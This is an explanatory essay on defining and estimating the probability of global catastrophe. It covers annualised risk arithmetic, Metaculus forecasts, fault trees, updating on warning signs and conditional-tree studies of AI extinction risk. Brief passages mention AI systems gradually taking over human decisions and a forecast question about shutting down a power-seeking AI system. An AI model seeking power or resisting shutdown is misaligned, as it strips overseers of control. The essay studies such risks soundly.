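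One way to cover these cases is to count any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests that the fraction might be 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Forecasters would then have to agree on what makes a future valuable, and philosophers disagree even about whether extinction would be very bad. People who lived through a tyrant's takeover also couldn't be sure that it was permanent. If the regime fell after 30 years, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe.

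Greaves therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that greatly reduces the *expected* value of the future, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. She tests this with a case called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows it is permanent, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If people later discover the truth, the value they expect from the future drops sharply, so a simple version of the definition would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather treat the discovery as evidence of a catastrophe that had already happened, so she considers only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. This fixes the definition, but it doesn't help a judge who has to settle a forecast before the truth is discovered.

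The best-known definitions, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, refer to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, these definitions exclude a global dictatorship that humanity has a 1% chance of overthrowing and that would otherwise last until humanity dies out. Nearly everyone would call this a catastrophe, but no potential has been lost because the best future remains possible. Greaves concludes that "potential" works best when it means expected value, which brings back the earlier difficulties.

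Researchers can avoid moral terms by defining catastrophe through physical conditions. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction, or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is exact, but nobody could confirm such a collapse until a million years had passed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add an outcome that would be even harder to date. Humanity might permanently lose its influence over the future by gradually handing decisions to AI systems, with no disaster and perhaps in material comfort.

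These outcomes are poorly suited to a figure that outsiders are supposed to check. They may still matter more than anything a death toll can capture, and a publisher can ask experts to judge them.

### One year and a hundred

A probability also needs a period. If the annual probability h stays constant, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is

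P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The earlier estimate of nuclear risk since 1945 implies a rate of 1.4% a year. At that rate, the probability of a catastrophe in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 1 − 0.986^74, or about 65%. Multiplying 1.4% by 74 would give an impossible 104%. A probability P over T years converts to an annual probability h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), so a 20% chance over a century is about 0.22% a year.

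This arithmetic is easy to get wrong over very long periods. Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, if the Earth could support people for another billion years. Thorstad (2023) replies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the reduction only looks small. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk per century below about two in a million. Many people who share Bostrom's concern put the current risk per century at 15 to 20%. Most of the required improvement would also have to happen in centuries that people alive today can do little about, so a public warning should cover a period in which its readers can act.

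Assuming a constant annual risk makes it easy to convert a probability from one period to another, but the assumption is often wrong. Grilo (2022) made it in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* to compare his own figures with a 2008 survey covering 2009 to 2099. Removing the years already past cut the survey's chance of extinction from 19% to 16.5% and its figure for AI from 5% to 4.3%. But the respondents are very unlikely to have thought AI as likely to wipe out humanity in 2010 as in 2060. If they placed nearly all the risk in later years, the AI figure should have stayed close to 5%.

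If the annual risk changes over time, a forecaster can give each year its own probability and multiply the chances of surviving each year. Suppose the risk is 0.5% a year for 30 years and then drops to 0.05% a year because people have learned to manage the new technologies. The chance of catastrophe over 74 years is then about 16%, compared with 31% if the risk stays at 0.5%, even though the first-year risk is the same in both cases.

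The formula also overstates long-run risk when a forecaster is unsure of the annual rate, even if that rate never changes. Suppose she thinks the true annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Her probability for next year is the average, 1.05%, which the formula turns into 54% over 74 years. But the low rate gives 7% and the high rate 78%, so her long-run probability should be about 42%. The formula keeps her annual figure fixed, whereas she should lower it after each safe year, because that year would be evidence for the lower rate.

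A warning measure probably needs two figures, one for the coming year and one for a long period. If a crisis doubled an annual risk of 0.5% for a single year, the one-year figure would double, but the probability over a century would rise only from 39.4% to 39.7%, and few readers would notice. A one-year figure, however, would barely reflect a technology that became dangerous in 2040, or warming that raised the risk of war over several decades.

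### Which hazard gets the blame

Holz asked Shapira to imagine that an AI system controlling nuclear weapons hallucinates and ends civilisation. Would the cause be nuclear weapons or AI? He also described a slower route, in which climate change displaces tens or hundreds of millions of people, countries fight over water and farmland, and the instability leads to nuclear war.

Shapira put the chance that climate change would directly kill half of humanity by 2050 at about 1%, compared with 20% for nuclear war. Holz agreed that direct deaths from climate change would probably be fewer in the coming decades. He preferred to compare a world with climate change to one without it, and argued that the other risks are significantly higher with climate change.

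The main figure can avoid the problem by counting deaths from any cause, but a breakdown by hazard can't. There are two ways to make the breakdown, and they give different results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 4%. Taking AI out of nuclear command would reduce it to 2%, halting further warming would reduce it to 3%, and abolishing the weapons would reduce it to zero. If the publisher sorts deaths by what killed people, it attributes all four percentage points to nuclear war. If it compares the risk with and without each hazard, as Holz suggests, nuclear weapons account for four points, AI for two and climate change for one. These add up to seven points, more than the total risk of four, because a single war can depend on several causes.

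Sorting by what killed people is better for a chart whose parts must add up to the total. Comparing worlds with and without each threat is more useful to a government, which needs to know how much each remedy would achieve. A publisher could reasonably offer both, provided nobody adds together the figures from the second method.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A warning may lead people to prevent the thing it warns about. Six of the worried participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered their estimates of AI risk, and three of them said that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention after the release of GPT-4. Those three were forecasting the danger together with humanity's response to it. Someone forecasting the risk under the old policies would have had no reason to lower their estimate because of that attention.

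The Clock's defenders compare the Bulletin to a doctor who judges what could happen without treatment, so they seem to mean a forecast that assumes existing policies continue. Such a forecast is useful to anyone choosing new policies. But policies never stay the same for long, and once they change, the outcome can't test the forecast.

An unconditional forecast can be tested, but it has to account for the effect of publishing it. Suppose the risk would be 2% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in the published figure prompts precautions that lower the risk by half a point. Publishing 2% would lower the risk to 1%, so the forecast would be too high. The only accurate forecast would be about 1.33%, because publishing that figure would lower the risk to the same level. Publishing a higher figure could also raise the risk, if a government responded by putting its missiles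 on alert.

Publishing one more number is unlikely to change the next year's risk much. Over a century, the response to it could matter a great deal, so forecasters need to know whether to include that response in their estimates. The simplest arrangement is an unconditional main figure with pairs of conditional forecasts beside it. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely nuclear war is if the United States and Russia agree on new warhead limits by June 2027, and how likely it is if they don't.

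### The gap on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters once gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100. This seems to contradict the Ragnarok series, which implied a chance of near extinction of 12.16% based on the community's forecasts and 3.66% based on Metaculus's own, about 40 and 12 times as high.

Definitions explain much of the gap, but not all of it. Near extinction in the series means a 95% fall in population, which leaves survivors. Metaculus has a question that connects the two events, on whether extinction would follow within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. In autumn 2025, the forecast was 22% on the page for jzima's question about extinction. An earlier snapshot of *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* showed 30%, with only 36 forecasters and a range of 6.5% to 60%. At 22%, the community's 12.16% chance of a 95% fall becomes a 2.7%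 chance of extinction, and the 3.66% becomes 0.8%. Those are still about nine and three times the 0.3% that forecasters gave directly.

The current figures are much more consistent with each other. The forecast on Tamay's question about a 10% fall in population was 35% in late 2025. For most hazards, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) has one question on whether the hazard will be the cause if such a catastrophe occurs, and another on whether the population will then fall by 95%. The last column of this table shows the product of the three probabilities, using the latest available values from 2025 and 2026.

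| Hazard | Chance that it is the cause | Chance of a 95% fall if it is | Implied chance of a 95% fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | 49% | 0.4% |

These add up to about 4%, but the five hazards cover only 82.5% of catastrophes. If the rest are as deadly as the series' "other risk", for which forecasters give a 23.9% chance of a 95% fall, the total is about 5.5%. Multiplying these totals by the 22% chance that extinction follows gives 0.9 to 1.2%, close to the 1% on the extinction question.

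The table also shows that a publisher's choice of threshold affects which hazard looks most urgent. AI, biotechnology and nuclear war are about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI is about five times as likely as biotechnology and seven times as likely as nuclear war to cause a 95% fall in population.

The agreement may not last, because the inputs have changed a lot under the same definitions. In October 2024, forecasters on Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95%. By mid-2026, the figure on Metaculus was 30%. Combined with the other October 2024 values, the 68% implied a 7.5% chance of near extinction from AI, almost three times the current estimate. The number of forecasters had grown from 226 to 329, so newcomers may account for some of the fall.

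Other inconsistencies do not come from definitions. Grilo found in 2022 that the series implied a 7.20% chance of a 95% fall caused by AI but only a 4.16% chance of one from any cause, which cannot be the lower of the two. More recently, forecasters gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (will_aldred, 2024, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*). Metaculus forecasters expect such AI around 2033, so their chance of extinction by 2100 should be at least close to 2%, but it is 1%. Rounding may explain part of the difference. The rest is most likely because different people answer each question and nobody has to make the answers consistent.

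### A model question

The death of a tenth of humanity seems the best compromise as a definition of catastrophe for the main figure. It is terrible enough to deserve the attention the Clock gets, and survivors could determine whether it had happened. This definition would exclude a permanent tyranny that killed few people and a famine that killed a billion over 50 years, so the publisher should state these exclusions beside the number and ask experts about those outcomes separately.

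The publisher could put the same question for the next hundred years, moving both dates forward each January. A further question could cover severity, by asking whether the population would fall by 95% within 25 years if the catastrophe occurred. The one-year question might read:

> **Will a global catastrophe begin between 1 January and 31 December 2027?** A global catastrophe is a disaster or chain of connected disasters that, within five years of its beginning, causes excess deaths equal to at least 10% of the people alive when it began. It begins on the first day of the first calendar month in which it causes at least one million excess deaths. Excess deaths are deaths above the number in the last United Nations projection published before that month. Deaths from any cause or combination of causes count, including famine and disease that follow a war. Forecasters should give the probability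 of such a catastrophe, allowing for whatever governments and other people may do, including in response to this forecast. By the end of 2034, three demographic institutes, which the publisher names before the question opens, will each estimate the excess deaths, and the middle estimate will settle the question. If an institute can't report, the next one on a published list of substitutes will take its place.

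## Turn evidence into a probability

Nobody can estimate the probability of a global catastrophe by counting past ones. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes three obstacles. Some hazards are so rare that they have left little evidence, others have no precedent, and others would come from several dangers acting together. Toby Ord based his estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century on his own judgment of each risk, and he meant it only to show the right order of magnitude. A publisher that revises its estimate every year needs methods that other people can follow and criticise.

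### Ten methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They informally rated ten methods on how well each uses available evidence (rigour), how it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy and communication.

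| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Past frequencies and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
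| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on everything. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion given without reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Beard and colleagues recommend more structured elicitation from experts and complain that researchers keep repeating badly made estimates when better ones exist.

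One of the philosophical arguments, the doomsday argument, uses no evidence about any hazard. Suppose a person alive today is equally likely to be living at any point in humanity's history, past and future. She then has a 2.5% chance of living in the last 2.5% of it. If our species is 200,000 years old, living in that last part would mean that at most about 5,100 years remain, so the argument gives a 2.5% chance of extinction within that time. Another version gives a 20% chance within a century. Such reasoning might supply a starting estimate, but it is no use for a public warning, because the result would be the same if a war broke out tomorrow.

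A researcher can instead adapt a large scientific model of epidemics, the climate or asteroid orbits. Modellers seldom build such models to study catastrophes, so the worst results lie at the edge of what they can represent. Experts then argue over whether an extreme result is a real danger or a fault in the model.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the review the same year. His summary, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, explains that the probability of a catastrophe is the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war, multiplied by the chance that its harm passes the chosen threshold. If nuclear war has an annual probability of 1%, and one nuclear war in ten would kill a tenth of humanity, the annual probability of a global catastrophe from nuclear war is 0.1%. Most of the studies in the review estimated only the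 chance of the event.

Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results are the hardest to use, and he doubted that a number is always worth the effort. A government should take a precaution that has no downside however large or small the risk is, but few precautions have no downside. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that better methods tend to be harder to use, but thought researchers could easily improve both the quality of their estimates and the ease of making them. Their original review had suggested some improvements that take little effort, such as explaining the reasoning behind an estimate and stating how uncertain it is.

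### Decades without nuclear war

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The 77 years without one, from 1950 to 2026, are good evidence against a very high annual probability. If the annual probability had been 3.8%, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war in all 77 years would have been about 5%.

The record is much weaker evidence for choosing among the lower rates. Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to estimate the rate of something that hasn't happened. After s events in n years, it puts the chance of an event next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no nuclear war in 77 years, that is 1/79, or about 1.3%. But the rule assumes at the start that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, which nobody believes about nuclear war. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.1% instead, and is as sure of it as if she had already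 seen a thousand years without a nuclear war. After 77 more, her estimate is 0.093%. Laplace's rule gives a figure almost fourteen times hers because it starts from a different assumption.

The answer also depends on what counts as an event. If the American atomic bombings of 1945 count as a nuclear war, there has been one event in 82 years, and the rule gives 2.4%.

The underlying danger may also have changed. The virologist Ron Fouchier argued that anyone using old records of laboratory accidents has to allow for improving safety standards. David Manheim, who studies pandemic risk, argued that history may understate the danger from disease, because people now travel more, live in larger cities and keep animals in factory farms. A forecaster has to decide how much to adjust the old frequency for such changes, and can't work that out from the frequency itself.

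### Near misses

Counting near misses is one way to get more information from a short record. Beard and colleagues take an example from Gordon Woo, who studies disaster risk. If asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year, a century has a 67% chance of passing without a strike, and anyone who then relied on strikes alone would underestimate the risk. Near passes can correct this. An asteroid that passes at random within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre has about a one in a hundred chance of hitting it, ignoring gravity, because the Earth covers a hundredth of the area of a circle that size. If astronomers counted 40 such passes in a century, they would expect 0.4 strikes per century, or a probability of about 0.4% a year.

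The method works for asteroids because geometry gives the chance that a near pass would have been a hit. Nobody has an equivalent for a false missile warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that there have been five serious false alarms in 77 years, or 6.5% a year, and that officers caught all of them. Laplace's rule puts the chance that they fail to catch the next one at 1/7, so the annual probability of war from a false alarm is about 0.9%. If historians then discover another 15 alarms that officers also caught, the rate of alarms quadruples, but the estimate rises only to 1.2%. It rises so little because the additional alarms are also evidence that the safeguards work. The discovery should worry us much more if the documents show that some of the 15 ended safely by luck.

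Analysts of nuclear war have used near misses in several ways. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* compares two of them. The engineer Martin Hellman inferred an annual risk from past years and close calls, while Wallace and colleagues studied American false-alarm records and found a high probability of a severe false alarm during a prolonged crisis. The two results can both be right, even if they seem to conflict, because most years don't contain a prolonged crisis.

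### What survivors can't see

Survivors can't have a record of a past disaster that would have killed everyone. Researchers call this gap the anthropic shadow. Suppose the laws of physics make planets safe in one universe, while in another most planets are destroyed before anyone on them can write history. In both universes, everyone who lives to check will find no such disaster in their records. So our survival so far isn't enough to show which kind of universe we live in.

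Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a way around this for disasters that would destroy whole planets. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction became likely. The Earth formed rather late, which is evidence that the disasters are rare. The argument depends on a model of when planets form, which is also uncertain, though probably less so.

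The bias is slight for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because nine people in ten would survive to record it. The absence of such a nuclear war since 1949 is therefore real but limited evidence. The bias grows with severity and matters most for extinction. This is another reason to define the catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity.

### From small disasters to large ones

When large disasters are missing from the record, researchers often extrapolate from smaller ones. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the risk of extinction from bioweapons in three ways: from a 2008 survey of conference participants, from earlier risk assessments, and from simple models. The median survey response was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. In one of the models, deaths from biological warfare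 and terrorism follow a power law, meaning that the chance of a death toll above x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. They call the results initial guesses or rough orders of magnitude.

An estimate from a power law depends heavily on the power. Suppose the chance that some kind of disaster kills more than a million people is 5% a year. With a power of −0.5, the chance that one kills more than 830 million, a tenth of humanity, is about 0.17% a year. With a power of −1, it is 0.006%, almost thirty times lower. A researcher with data on only a few dozen small disasters may be unable to tell which power is right. Very large disasters may also have different causes from small ones. For example, an accidental laboratory leak and a deliberate attack with several engineered pathogens may not follow the same power law.

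### Models that multiply steps

A forecaster can also break an unprecedented event into steps that are easier to judge. If each step has to happen for the catastrophe to follow, its probability is the product of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Take four invented figures for an accidental nuclear war:

- A serious false alarm reaches a country's leaders: 5% a year.
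- They believe it: 10%.
- They launch before anyone corrects it: 10%.
- The war kills a tenth of humanity: 20%.

The product is 0.01% a year. It looks careful, but it could easily be several times too low.

One reason is that belief and launch both depend on whether there is a crisis. Suppose leaders are in a crisis 10% of the time, and each step has a 5% chance in calm periods and a 55% chance in a crisis. Averaged over all periods, each step has a 10% chance, so a forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies 10% by 10% and gets 1%. But the chance of both is 30% in a crisis and 0.25% in calm periods, so the true average is 3.25%. The annual risk is therefore about 0.033%, more than three times the first answer. The forecaster should have asked how likely leaders are to launch once they have believed an alarm. That chance is 32.5% in this example, because leaders who believe a false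 alarm are usually in a crisis already.

The model also omits every other route to nuclear war. If a conventional war between nuclear powers has a 2% annual probability, a 5% chance of going nuclear and the same 20% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, that route adds 0.02 percentage points, making the total more than five times the original product. Omitting a route always makes the estimate too low. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) analyse scenarios in which AI takes over important decisions, but leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. They warn that the total risk from AI is therefore greater than their analysis covers.

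Safety engineers organise such calculations as fault trees. They start with the failure and work backwards, marking which causes must occur together and which would be enough alone. Anthony Barrett, Baum and a colleague used one to study accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A Bayesian network is more flexible because it gives each event a probability for each combination of its causes. The modeller can then show a crisis affecting several steps at once, and update the whole network when new information arrives. But a Bayesian network requires many more judgments, and when there is little evidence, the result depends heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions.

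The structure doesn't determine the inputs either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four steps to estimate the risk of war from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He said he chose his evidence so as not to appear "alarmist", and a sceptic could just as easily choose in the other direction.

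### When the model is wrong

Any calculated probability depends on the calculation being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what follows from this when the result is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

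One in a thousand is a conservative estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored reactions in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

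Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, mostly by making black holes. They also examine an earlier fear that the collider at Brookhaven in New York might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. One analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the chance of this below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimate. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument had ignored the anthropic shadow. Their corrected estimate was lower, below one in a trillion per year.

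A second team of physicists made a different mistake. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the team calculated an upper limit of about one in 5,000 on the chance of disaster and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". They revised the limit to one in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems with the analysis. Both corrections show that expert calculations can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They are not evidence that colliders are dangerous, because both lowered the estimates.

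The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk in the first example is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. They think their reasoning still permits actions like dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world and seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. The adjustment therefore matters most when a catastrophe has a plausible mechanism and the evidence of safety rests on one long argument. Independent arguments help because all of them would have to fail. For example, one safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why any black holes the collider made would be harmless.

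Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong changes a published probability of catastrophe proportionally more when the modelled risk is small. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the true annual risk is 1% if it is. A modelled risk of 0.01% becomes about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as high, while a modelled risk of 0.5% becomes only 0.55%. A publisher should therefore be most suspicious of the smallest entries in a breakdown by hazard.

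### Updating on a warning sign

Once there is a starting figure, news should change it. The cleanest way to calculate the change uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a signal if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if none is. Suppose that a year before New START expired in February 2026, a forecaster put the annual probability of catastrophe at 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. She thought the treaty had a 66% chance of expiring if a catastrophe was coming and a 60% chance if not. Her likelihood ratio is 1.1, and multiplying her odds by it raises her probability to 0.55%. Another forecaster also started at 0.5% but thought the chances were 90% and 45%. His ratio is 2, which raises his probability to 1%.

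Neither forecaster can prove the other wrong, because the likelihood ratio is a judgment about how the signal leads to war or what else it reveals. A doctor can find the ratio for a blood test by counting results among people with and without the disease, but nobody has a set of worlds with and without global catastrophes in which to count expired treaties. The formula lets others see the judgment and what follows from it, but doesn't make the judgment more accurate.

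If a treaty has a 60% chance of expiring, its expiry can raise the probability of catastrophe by at most a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. An event that everyone expects therefore can't justify a large increase. If expiry would raise the first forecaster's estimate from 0.5% to 0.55%, renewal should lower it to about 0.43%, so that the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 0.5%. A publisher could announce both figures in advance. If the chance of expiry had risen to 95% by January 2026 and nothing else had changed, her estimate should already have been 0.54%. The Bulletin's board reasonably took the end of the treaty into account on 27 January, nine days before it happened, but moving the hand again for the same reason in 2027 would be a mistake.

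Related signals make it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a treaty expires, inspections stop and both governments announce new warheads, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8 and raises a probability of 0.5% to 3.9%. But inspections usually stop when the treaty requiring them ends, and bad relations between the two governments may explain all three events. Each ratio should therefore be estimated given the signals already counted. If that reduces the second and third ratios to 1.05 each, the combined ratio is about 2.2 and the probability is 1.1%. A board that lists great-power rivalry, the end of arms control and new weapons as separate reasons for alarm also risks counting the same evidence more than once, even if it never multiplies ratios.

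### Conditional trees

A conditional tree helps a team choose in advance which signals to watch, which the updating formula doesn't do. In the plan by Karger and colleagues, a team starts with a distant outcome, such as nuclear war, and looks for earlier events that would change its probability the most. It should be clear within a few years whether the events near the base of the tree have happened. The team then estimates the chance of each event, given what has happened earlier on that branch. Under the plan, teams would practise on games such as Battleship, where researchers can compare the teams' questions with the best possible ones.

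An illustrative tree in the same paper concerns an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2070. Its first question is whether an AI system will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. The next is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045. With the higher risks on the strong-AI branch, as the accompanying explanation implies, the tree looks like this:

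| APPS score above 70% by 2030 | Growth above 15% by 2045 | Chance of this path | Risk at the end of it | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (45%) | 22.5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Yes (50%) | No (55%) | 27.5% | 8% | 2.2% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 45% | 1% | 0.45% |

The total risk is 7.4%. If AI passes the programming test, it rises to 13.4%, and if not, it falls to 1.4%.

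Karger and colleagues grade a question by its evidence ratio. A panel of superforecasters estimates the final risk on each branch. The ratio is the difference between the panel's mean forecasts on the two branches, divided by the average of the two branches' standard deviations plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. In the AI tree, the means differ by 12 points. If the standard deviation were 6 points on the strong-AI branch and 2 on the other, the average would be 4 and the ratio about 3. The first question in the paper's second tree is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The risk is the same on both branches, so the ratio is zero.

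A high ratio means that the answer would change the panel's minds and that its members agree on how much, though they could all be wrong. The ratio also doesn't account for how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of a wider nuclear war, but Karger and colleagues put its chance below one in 100,000, so the panel would probably learn little by waiting for it. A deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea would change the risk much less, but they put its chance at 1 to 10%. They advise teams to look for questions that balance how much the event would change the risk against how likely it is.

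The programming test is long out of date as a measure of advanced AI, even though the tree's deadline for it is 2030. If nobody updates a tree, its first question will soon stop separating dangerous futures from safe ones. Someone has to keep replacing the questions and record when and why, so that readers can tell whether the probability changed because of the world or because of the tree.

### A test on AI risk

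McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the method for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, and then named plausible events that would change that probability substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them.

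Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers made a shortlist using these quick answers and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the final questions, and eleven experts also answered random subsets of the shortlist. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction from AI was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

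The researchers scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. If an event has probability c, and the risk of extinction is now p but would become p₁ if the event happened and p₀ if it didn't, the score is

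1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

An event with a 50% chance of happening scores 1.7% if it would raise a 0.1% risk to 0.15% by happening and lower it to 0.05% by not happening. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. But that event would have raised the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%, so it scored 25%.

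The comparison set was ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and a similar website, Manifold Markets. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the superforecasters' scores averaged nine times higher for the interview questions than for the comparison set, a statistically significant difference. For later questions, they averaged eleven times higher, but that difference could have been due to chance. The average scores below show how much the two groups disagreed about which questions would be informative.

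| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk, by 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems restrict many people's voting, travel or money, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that was seeking power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy AI investment with little progress on safety, by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
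| No capable AI system that passes tests of alignment, by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI matches human intelligence, by 2040 (from Metaculus) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

These results only weakly support the claim that asking experts directly finds better questions. The websites' questions weren't written as indicators of extinction, and only superforecasters rated the full comparison group. The experts found the Metaculus question about human-level AI more informative than most of the questions from the interviews. Single answers also had a large effect. Without the one score of 25%, the superforecasters' average for the question about restrictions on voting, travel and money would be about 0.5%, well below several of the others.

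Timing is a bigger concern for a publisher who needs early warnings. By the experts' estimates, the answers to interview questions resolving by 2030 would remove an average of only 0.6% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070. If they are right, they will learn little about the danger from news in the next few years, and most of what they would like to know will arrive too late to be much use as a warning.

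Seven of the superforecasters later gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events, which made a full tree. Their estimate of extinction risk would fall to 0.3 times its current level if none of the four happened, and rise to 10.7 times that level if all four did. That current estimate was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two people had raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios, may explain this. If the exercise was the cause, working through a tree can change a forecast before any of the events in it has happened.

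The work was slow and expensive, and the experts were more willing to suggest questions than to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues proposed shorter interviews and some help from language models, and posted several of the best questions on two forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute has since published work on biological risks from language models and a benchmark for comparing human and AI forecasters. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), a writer who signs as Molly, with Rajashree Agrawal, suggested that forecasters borrow someone else's tree and fill in their own probabilities. Two people who did this could see whether they disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would mean.

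So far, the scores measure only how much forecasters expect to change their minds. The study's questions begin to resolve in 2030, when researchers can compare those expectations with how much the forecasters actually change their minds.

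## Choose the forecasters and ask them about very small probabilities

Every method of turning evidence into a probability depends on judgment, and two groups of careful people can give answers that differ by a factor of ten. A publisher could ask domain experts, who know the hazard but have seldom tracked the accuracy of their own forecasts. It could ask superforecasters, whose good records come from questions that resolved within about two years. An open platform such as Metaculus costs little and updates constantly, but anyone who chooses to answer can shift the forecast. Members of the public know the least, but their answers are a useful benchmark, because if experts give a similar figure, it may reflect little expertise. AI systems could answer the same question every hour.

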